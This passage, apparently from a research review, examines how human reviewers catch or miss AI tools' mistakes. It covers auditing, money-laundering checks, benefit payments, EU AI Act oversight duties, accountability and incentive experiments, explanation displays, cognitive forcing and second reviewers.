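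The AI caught at least one mistake that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. One expert admitted not knowing enough to judge this. The AI's specific objection gave that expert something to look up, whereas watching the video again would not have helped.

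### Money laundering, tax and benefit payments

Published tests of AI tools for money-laundering checks tend to measure how useful analysts find the tools, not how often analysts catch the tools' mistakes. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts used it for a month. Over 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the old rules, and the analysts reported that the AI's written explanations reduced their mental effort. Their effort may have fallen because the evidence was easier to use or because they examined less of it. If the analysts' own decisions determined which alerts counted as worthwhile, persuasive explanations could also have raised the 89% figure without making the alerts any better.

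In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated AI drafts of suspicious-activity reports, which financial firms send to the authorities. They gave the drafts an average of 70% for completeness and estimated a 61% saving in time. A test with planted errors could reveal mistakes that the investigators overlooked, which ratings like these cannot do.

Experiments on tax and privacy reviewers are hard to find. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the US Treasury and the IRS, notes that a human examiner reviews every case the AI selects. It also reports experts' concern that examiners may hesitate to overrule the selection, but does not measure how often this happens.

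Without measurements of how often reviewers correct flagged errors, researchers have to assume a rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on food benefits for low-income households in the United States. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, combining AI flags with risk scores brings 26 of 27 jurisdictions below 6%. This assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check after a flag, and that false flags waste time but never cause a wrong correction. If reviewers corrected 60%, 24 jurisdictions would fall below 6%.

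Chohlas-Wood tests several such changes and finds that the combined approach remains cheaper than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions. But each test applies one correction rate to every kind of flagged error, although the rate in the emissions experiment ranged from 31% to 82% depending on the kind of error. If reviewers are worst at correcting the errors that involve the most money, an average rate will overstate the savings.

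### Which features separate help from harm

The strongest findings concern the effort of objecting, because Beck and colleagues varied it at random while keeping the evidence the same. The court tool made both answers equally easy to enter and shortened the search for evidence. Offices, however, often let reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but require them to fill in a form to reject it. The emissions result suggests that reviewers will accept more mistakes under this arrangement, even if the form also discourages unfounded objections.

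The experiments also differed in tool accuracy and training, so the court tool's success can't be attributed to its citations alone. The court tool was right about 93% of the time, whereas only 43% of the scored emissions figures were right. The law students had just completed a training session with real examples, while the online workers had read three screens of instructions. Citations would probably have helped less in the emissions experiment, where the table was already on the screen. Participants who misunderstood what a figure had to cover needed an explanation of the rule.

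AI is also more likely to help when a document can settle the question. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people make more than 7,000 judgements to test AI suggestions in tasks where several answers are plausible. They warn that reviewing AI labels in such tasks can change which labels people choose. If an organisation then uses those labels to evaluate the AI, the AI will look more accurate than it would against independent judgements. Privacy reviewers may face the same problem when they decide whether a use of personal data is fair. Reviewers can keep their judgements independent by recording them before seeing the AI's, as the video experts did, but then they do all the work the tool was meant to save.

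## Accountability rules, incentives and their tests

Employers often respond to missed mistakes by making a named person answer for the result, and lawmakers and professional bodies have taken a similar approach to AI tools. This gives the reviewer more to lose from a mistake, but it does not make the evidence clearer or the reviewer better at reading it. In theory, it should therefore prevent more errors from checking too little than errors from misreading the evidence.

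### Legal and professional duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August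 2030 in any case.

Many audit and inspection tools will probably never come under the article. Checking company accounts is not on the list of sensitive uses, and lawmakers explained in 2026 that a tool used only for non-safety aspects of quality control does not count as a safety component.

Even where the article applies, the duty to raise awareness falls on the provider, while the reviewer's employer decides the workload, the training and the time for each case. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out this mismatch in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias as part of that duty. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may only notify users that the bias exists. Providers could also protect themselves by encouraging reviewers to doubt the system's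 output, since the employer and the people affected would bear the consequences of needless corrections.

Auditors already have binding duties, including professional scepticism. The explanatory material to International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised) lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken scepticism, and the standard makes the partner who leads an audit responsible for its overall quality. In the United States, for audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, auditors who use technology-assisted analysis to pick out items for investigation must consider whether those items indicate a misstatement, a weak control or a new risk. In the UK, the FRC's guidance allows lighter review of tools with a good record in testing.

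Unlike the EU rules for airport screeners, none of these rules sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. They regulate attitudes, procedures and who is in charge, so a firm can comply without knowing how many of a tool's mistakes its staff miss.

### What accountability can and cannot change

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) defines responsibility as the duty to complete a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Process accountability requires reviewers to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability means others judge them on whether it was right. Pay can reward either the process or the outcome, but a bonus for right decisions does not require reviewers to explain them.

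Lijo's model of checking time shows what higher personal stakes can achieve. Suppose a tool gets 5% of drafts wrong. In three of every five wrong drafts, the reviewer can find the error, which takes five minutes of looking on average. In the other two, the reviewer misunderstands a rule and will accept the error however long they look. A repair takes ten minutes. The result depends on how much time the reviewer personally stands to lose from a missed error:

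| Reviewer's loss from a missed error | Checking time per draft | Drafts with an error the reviewer could have found | Drafts with a misread error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | none | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 600 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 2% | 2.85% |
| 6,000 minutes | 17.9 minutes | 0.08% | 2% | 2.08% |

When the stakes first increase tenfold, the reviewer starts checking and removes over 40% of the errors. A second tenfold increase nearly triples the checking time but removes only another 0.77 points, because the reviewer misreads most of the remaining errors.

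The stakes also depend on whether anyone will discover the mistake. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, a penalty worth 600 minutes amounts to an expected loss of 60 minutes, and the reviewer checks nothing. This is a particular problem in auditing, where a wrong valuation may go unnoticed for years.

Accountability can also create errors by encouraging defensive decisions. Suppose a reviewer has read the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool is wrong. Their employer blames staff twice as severely for overriding a correct tool as for following an incorrect one. The expected blame is 40% × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 60% × 1 = 0.6 for following, so the reviewer minimizes blame by accepting a result they think is probably wrong. If the result is wrong, accepting it counts as a misreading error because the reviewer had looked at sufficient evidence, but better training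 in reading evidence would not have prevented it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may be afraid to override a system in case its recommendation later turns out to have been correct. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

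### Being accountable for accuracy

The best-known tests come from flight simulations. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and made fewer errors. Accountability for response times or for tracking a moving target did not have the same benefit. An audit firm that holds staff accountable for deadlines and budgets should therefore not expect that accountability to make them check AI output more.

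Accuracy is an outcome, so these results qualify a common claim in accountability research. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which performance improved when people were accountable for the decision process but not when they were accountable for the outcome. Outcome accountability may have worked better in the simulator because students could easily improve their accuracy by checking the gauges that contradicted the aid, which were always in view and, as the students knew, always right. An auditor who is accountable for a correct valuation has no equally reliable reading to check it against.

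Another experiment suggests that accountability matters most when a tool is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched a display for friendly and enemy targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

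In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their strategies for using the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. A sense of accountability may improve checking, or conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Reminders may also do little for professionals who already feel answerable for their work.

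People can stop feeling responsible even when they know that a tool makes mistakes. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives further results from the experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator with or without an aid. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered this question after the task, so some may have been excusing mistakes they had noticed.

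### Warnings, instructions and reminders

In a second experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training, which is directly relevant to the EU's duty to raise awareness. All 144 students learned that the aid could be wrong. One group also learned that they could verify its instructions, and a second group that they had to. The third group also had to verify everything, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

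| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", plus training about the errors | 2.59 |

The group warned about automation bias followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the others, but it still followed over 40% of them. The order to verify made no significant difference by itself, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. None of these measures reduced omission errors. A warning about automation bias may therefore help when a tool makes a wrong suggestion, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to help when the tool overlooks something.

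Kupfer and colleagues compared a warning about mistakes with a reminder of responsibility. Their 93 participants, mostly students, played personnel managers. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had not recognised. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

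A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information. The third group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Control | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
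|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Time on applicants' interview transcripts, second task | 15 seconds | 32 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Right applicants chosen, first task (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second task (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased checking on the two measures in the table, but not on most of the others. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, although participants who received it reported feeling more responsible. Neither message significantly improved participants' choices. Warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly than control participants rated theirs, so the extra checking may have given them unjustified confidence.

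Checking may still have been useful despite these results. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second, but people who open more pages may also be better at judging applicants. The control group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also excluded four participants who had worked unusually fast, and such people may most need a warning.

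Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder failed because it concerned the outcome rather than the process. But participants in that group expected questions about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability. This expectation may have been too mild to have an effect, since they had no reason to fear the questions. Participants in all groups may also have expected the researchers to evaluate them.

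Process accountability is also weak when reviewers can complete the required steps without properly assessing the evidence. A firm might require reviewers to open every source and record that they did, but many of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the capsule experiments would have met that requirement. Requiring reviewers to explain what each source showed would be a more demanding test.

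### Accountability to someone with a preference

People who have to justify a decision often consider what their audience wants to hear. Koreff and Perreault tested this with 84 auditors, according to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*. The auditors assessed a client's valuation of a business unit. The client's analysis supported the value in its accounts, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies that made the valuation too high.

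Some auditors learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits were too sceptical, and others that the partner thought they were not sceptical enough. The researchers also described the firm's analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner thought earlier audits were too sceptical, auditors gave more weight to evidence that favoured the client, but only if they believed the tool was more sophisticated. When the partner thought earlier audits were not sceptical enough, the tool's description made no difference.

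The partner's concern removed one irrelevant influence but may have replaced it with another. Auditors who knew their supervisor wanted more scepticism had a reason to doubt the client's figure even if they didn't understand what was wrong with it. Doubt was right in this case, but the experiment had no version in which the valuation was sound, so it can't show whether the auditors' judgement improved.

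An employer's interests can influence reviewers in a similar way even when no one states them. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. If reviewers are accountable only to an employer who benefits from the AI's mistakes, more accountability could make their reviews worse.

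### Choosing advice that is easy to defend

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) examined how accountability affects the choice between human and algorithmic advice. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar houses. Half were deciding whether to sell, and half needed a figure for a business loan application, which a lender would review.

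Participants then received an estimate 6% below their own, from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and could revise their figure. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

| Purpose and adviser | No accuracy figure | Told of 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell, algorithm | 53% | 65% |
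| Loan application, algorithm | 72% | 70% |
| Loan application, estate agent | 58% | 79% |

When people had no information about accuracy, they relied more on the algorithm if a lender would see their figure. They may have thought an algorithm's estimate would look more objective. In another experiment, people who aimed to be objective preferred the algorithm over the agent more strongly than people who aimed to be accurate did. This fits the idea that accountable people look for advice that is easy to defend.

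Evidence of 90% accuracy then increased reliance on the agent by 21 points in the loan task but did not significantly change reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that accountable people pay more attention to the 10% of cases an algorithm gets wrong. Alternatively, participants may have already assumed the algorithm was accurate, so they learned little from the figure.

As in Ulla and Commerford's experiment with online participants, the advice depended on each person's first estimate, so the results measure reliance rather than accuracy. The loan application was also a weak form of accountability, since no participant had a real loan at stake. On a seven-point scale, concern about justifying the advice averaged 3.82 for the loan and 3.44 for the sale.

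Aghazadeh and colleagues note that most studies of reporting decisions have found that people rely less on algorithms than on human advisers, especially when they expect a regulator to inspect their work. An auditor who can't explain an AI system's estimate to an inspector may prefer a specialist's estimate that is easier to defend, even if the system is more accurate. Accountability could therefore lead people to rely too much on AI in one office and too little in another, depending on what those who check their decisions will accept.

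### Paying for answers and rewarding scepticism

Financial rewards can increase effort even when people don't have to explain their decisions. Larger rewards made the students in Dean and Neligh's experiment more accurate, although the small bonus in the emissions experiment made no clear difference. Neither result shows what an audit firm could achieve through salaries and promotions, which are worth far more but depend on many things besides catching a tool's mistakes.

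Employers can also undermine review by rewarding volume. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare claims to identify supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices and had the authority to object to them. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed the notices without proper review because internal policies and performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

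Rewards based on results cause a subtler problem when most warnings are false. Suppose an analytic test raises 20 warnings of fraud, one of which is real, and each takes five hours to investigate. Investigating all 20 is sensible if missing the fraud would be very damaging, but a supervisor who judges only by results will see 95 of the 100 hours as wasted. An auditor who expects this will learn to dismiss warnings, much as the airport screeners did after many false alarms.

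Supervisors seem to judge auditors' scepticism by its outcome. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues found that supervisors rated auditors less favourably for appropriate scepticism if it had not uncovered a misstatement. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues studied a possible remedy, rewarding justified scepticism whether or not it uncovers a problem. They found that these rewards and false alarms had opposing effects on auditors' readiness to act on a warning.

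Consistent rewards are a form of process accountability, because the supervisor judges the decision to investigate by what the auditor knew at the time. They should reduce errors made by auditors who notice a warning but do not follow it up. They won't help an auditor who investigates but misunderstands the evidence. If supervisors reward every investigation rather than only justified ones, auditors will also waste time on warnings that don't need investigating, so firms would still need to know how often each test raises a false alarm.

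### Second reviewers

Many organisations add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Under the AI Act, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification by certain remote biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

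If two reviewers work independently and each misses 20% of mistakes, together they should miss only 4%. But each may put in less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

Skitka tested this with automation in the training experiment, where 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students who worked alone.

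Across all the crews, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If students working alone missed 54% and the two in a pair checked independently, both would miss only about 29%, or 1.8 of the six. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of that size, but not one of half an instruction. The multiplication problems may have distracted the second student, so the result does not prove that social loafing was the cause. A busy manager who countersigns a junior's review may be distracted in much the same way.

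Second reviewers may also sensibly check less when they trust the first reviewer. In Lijo's model, a reviewer stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. A second reviewer who has the same stakes and skills, and trusts the first to have checked to that point, has no reason to check anything. But if the first reviewer expects the second to do the work, neither may check enough.

By contrast, in Bertović's experiments on materials testing, first inspectors who expected a second inspection worked as hard as those who worked alone. These inspectors evaluated the data themselves, whereas Skitka's pairs watched the same screen and saw the same wrong instructions. Hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second reviewer has recorded their own would prevent the second from simply agreeing. Their errors would still not be independent if both had already seen the same AI suggestion.

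A second reviewer can also correct misreading errors, but only if the two reviewers do not share the misunderstanding. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's rules. Two such reviewers would together catch 52% if their errors were independent. But if both had learned the same wrong definition of Scope 2, they would both confirm the wrong figure, even if each was fully accountable and read the table carefully.

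## Tests of better evidence and clearer displays

Besides changing what reviewers have to answer for, employers and software designers can change what reviewers see. They can supply a more accurate tool, make the evidence quicker to check, replace the tool's verdict with arguments for and against each possible answer, or hide the suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. In theory, these changes should affect the two kinds of error differently:

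| Change | Error it should reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate suggestions | Both, because there are fewer mistakes to miss | The chance of missing each mistake that remains |
| Evidence that is quicker to check | Reduced-checking errors | Misunderstandings of the evidence |
| Arguments for and against | Mainly misreading errors | Reviewers who skip the arguments |
| A required judgement before the suggestion | Reduced-checking errors | Rules that the reviewer has misunderstood |

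### Explanations that make checking easier

In many experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted its wrong suggestions as often as people who didn't, or more often, although designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happened because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone answering a question about a text could read the text in the time it took to study the AI's reasoning.

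They tested this idea with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one exit, correctly 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 online participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits in mazes of 50 by 50, where following a line is much easier than solving the maze alone.

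Another group read the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. They accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. The words gave the same information as the line, so the difference must come from the effort of using that information. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

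In another experiment, 114 people working on large mazes accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. This incentive was much stronger than the small bonus in the emissions experiment. The result supports the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Mistakes in documents are rarely obvious. If a Scope 2 figure was taken from the wrong row, a link to that row saves the reviewer from searching for it, but nothing in the row shows that it is the wrong one.

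### More detail from a specialist

Auditors often receive explanations they can't check at a glance. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether more detail changes how much weight auditors give to a specialist's evidence. Their 98 participants were audit managers with about seven years' experience on average. In the study's scenario, a fictional insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, but the audit firm's specialist calculated it needed $588 million. They disagreed mainly about how far travel would stay below its earlier level after the pandemic. The insurer expected 16%, and the specialist expected 10%.

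Some managers read that the specialist was a group of people, and others that it was an AI system. A brief memo gave the method and the travel forecast. A more specific version added five reasons for the forecast, one of which was that daily air travellers in the US had risen from about 109,000 to 1.2 million within a year. The managers then proposed an adjustment to the insurer's accounts:

| Specialist | Brief memo | Specific memo |
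|---|---|---|
| People | $19.2 million (69%) | $15.7 million (56%) |
| AI system | $12.8 million (46%) | $16.7 million (60%) |

The percentages are shares of the $28 million difference. Managers gave the human specialists much more weight than the AI system when the memo was brief, but gave the two similar weight when it was specific. The effect of the added detail on each source's influence is uncertain. If detail made no difference, chance would produce a rise this large in the AI system's influence 10% of the time, and a fall this large in the human specialists' influence 13% of the time.

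Managers still cared about the source even when they gave the evidence similar weight. Among those with the specific memo, managers rated the assumptions as more subjective if people had made them (5.6) than if the AI system had (4.3), although the wording was otherwise identical. The right adjustment depends on how much people would travel in the future, so it is unclear which group came closest to it. The detail may have stopped managers from unfairly discounting the AI's evidence, or it may just have made that evidence more convincing.

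### Persuading without informing

All five reasons in the specific memo supported the specialist's forecast, and such a list could persuade an auditor even if the forecast was poor. To test whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them, researchers need to attach it to both right and wrong suggestions. If it informs people, they accept more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. If it only persuades them, they accept more of both. By this test, the heatmaps in the factory experiment informed the workers, while those for radiologists also persuaded them to accept some wrong predictions. Commerford and Holman did not include a version of the case with a poor forecast. The same gap affects the finding that auditors who inherited a data test responded more to its warning if they had a memo about its development.

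There is evidence that explanations can persuade people to trust a model too much. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in people's decisions, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also notes that explanations can make people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. A model can easily produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and reading them feels like checking the answer even if the reader never opens the source.

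### Arguments for and against

A tool can avoid one-sided explanations by giving the case against each answer as well as the case for it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on reports of illegal content in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users report illegal posts, and users must give reasons.

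The 450 participants, all in Germany, looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal. They had to report the illegal posts, choose which provision of German law each one broke, and justify their choice. One post, for example, offered prescription painkillers for sale. The researchers divided participants into three equal groups:

- One group worked without AI.
- A comparison group saw a single provision highlighted as the AI's suggestion, with a short rationale.
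- The third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Its mistakes were of three types. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect of replacing the single suggestion with arguments, calculated from the paper's statistical model:

| Type of mistake | Example for a post that incites hatred | Odds of choosing the right provision |
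|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Public incitement to crime | About 11 times higher |
| Overbroad | Defamation of religions | About 4 times higher |
| Out of scope | Breach of privacy through photographs | About the same |

Across all three types, 74% of participants with arguments chose the right provision when the AI was wrong, compared with 46% of those with a single suggestion. Most of this 28-point gain came from the mistakes that were hardest to catch. Participants usually rejected out-of-scope suggestions without help, so the arguments made little difference there. For near misses, the arguments could plausibly have multiplied the odds of a correct choice by anywhere from 4 to 28.

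When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the other provisions, some of which had only placeholder text. Participants who saw these arguments still did much better than those who saw a single suggestion. However, the new display also removed the highlighted answer, which people could accept with little thought, and that change alone may explain the gain. Comparing accuracy with the group that had no AI would help to settle this, but the accuracy tests compare only the two AI groups.

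The written justifications give another reason to doubt that the arguments taught people to interpret the law better. Two trained raters found no reliable difference in quality between the three groups' justifications, though better interpretation might be expected to improve people's reasons as well as their choices. People in the comparison group may have understood the post well enough to find the right provision, but stopped considering alternatives once they saw the highlighted one. Their errors would then fall between misreading and reduced checking.

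A better choice of law did not lead to a milder response either. After an overbroad mistake, 92% of people given arguments chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those given a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Judging before the suggestion appears

"Cognitive forcing" refers to steps that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields like medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

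Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one with few. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

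When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% with one of the forcing steps and 49% without AI on the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment is evidence that some interruption helps, but not that recording a judgement first works better than a simple delay.

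Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own answer to a question before they saw the AI's, but this did not offset the harm from the AI's fabricated statements. People also relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write an answer first, perhaps because they had found it tiring. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

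There was a hint of this in the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete decision (finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could easily be due to chance. An unmotivated reviewer who is required to enter a judgement can simply guess.

People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, as the experts who rated teaching videos seemed to be. An office that wants the tool to correct its reviewers therefore has to get them to reconsider their first answers.

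### The price of extra steps

Displays that make people question wrong suggestions may also make them question right ones. The table compares accuracy in the two experiments. The figures for meals where the AI was right are approximate because they are calculated from overall accuracy.

| Task and display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, explained suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% |
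| Meals, forcing step | 67% | 27% |
| Illegal posts, single suggestion | 87% | 46% |
| Illegal posts, arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

On these figures, the forcing steps raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, and the arguments only if it is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions about illegal posts and 50 are wrong. Showing arguments instead of a single suggestion would prevent 14 errors where the tool was wrong and cause about 45 where it was right. The loss on right suggestions could be due to chance in the experiment, in which case the arguments might be worth having at any error rate. An office might also accept 45 needless corrections to prevent 14 serious mistakes. But a display that raises accuracy in a test where the AI is often wrong may not do so in ordinary use.

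When the AI was right, the median decision also took longer with arguments (236 seconds) than with a single suggestion (204 seconds). With that difference, 1,000 reports would take about nine more hours.

The effect on goodwill is harder to measure. Participants in the meal experiment found the system more complex with a forcing step, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with displays they trusted and liked less. If staff can switch off an unpopular display or click through it, an experiment in which participants had to use it will overstate the benefit. Managers who choose software by asking reviewers which version they prefer may choose the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes.

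Both Sekwenz and colleagues and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* suggest using the extra steps only when the AI is less confident. This would save time on routine items, but like the best policies in the fact-checking experiment, it depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated.

### When the tool gets better

A more accurate tool reduces errors without adding to the reviewer's work, so it seems to avoid all these drawbacks. However, developers may first fix the obvious mistakes, which reviewers are more likely to catch anyway. Suppose a tool extracts 1,000 figures and gets 100 wrong, 80 because of a wrong digit and 20 because they break a rule about what the figure should cover. If reviewers catch 82% of the wrong digits and 31% of the broken rules, as participants did in the emissions experiment, they miss about 28 mistakes.

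An improved version makes only 10 digit mistakes but still breaks the rules 20 times. With the same checking, 16 mistakes get through instead of 28. But reviewers miss a larger share of the mistakes, 52% instead of 28%, and find only 14 instead of 72. If finding so few convinces them that the tool no longer needs checking, all 30 mistakes get through, slightly more than before the improvement.

Some people describe losing the habit of checking this way. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. Others considered their tasks unimportant or thought checking defeated the purpose, like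 the respondent who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

These are self-reports, which may overstate how much people check. The reasons are still informative because they match both explanations for reduced checking. Some respondents believed the tool was reliable, and others did not think checking was worth the effort. A quarter of all respondents to the question compared the output with other sources, such as search engines or websites.

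About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the output contains only mistakes that are hard to notice. A misplaced decimal point in an emissions figure might look suspicious, but a plausible figure that leaves out a subsidiary would not. Near misses also reduced accuracy the most in the illegal-content experiment, so a reviewer who checks only when something looks odd will tend to miss the mistakes that a better tool still makes.

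The survey also tested wording for messages about AI mistakes. Respondents disliked general statements that AI can be wrong, and 70% already believed that it was at least sometimes. They responded better to instructions to verify the results, and some asked how to do so. For the improved tool in the example, a useful message would tell reviewers to confirm that each figure covers the whole company, because most of the remaining mistakes are of that kind.

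## Records, case reports and surveys from working practice

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers designed, so they knew the right answers in advance. At work, someone has to establish afterwards who was right, and there is seldom a record of what people looked at. Records from an airport and from professional sport do show how often experienced people make mistakes when the decisions are real. Published failures also give some idea of how an error gets past several people in turn.

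### Passengers' bags judged twice

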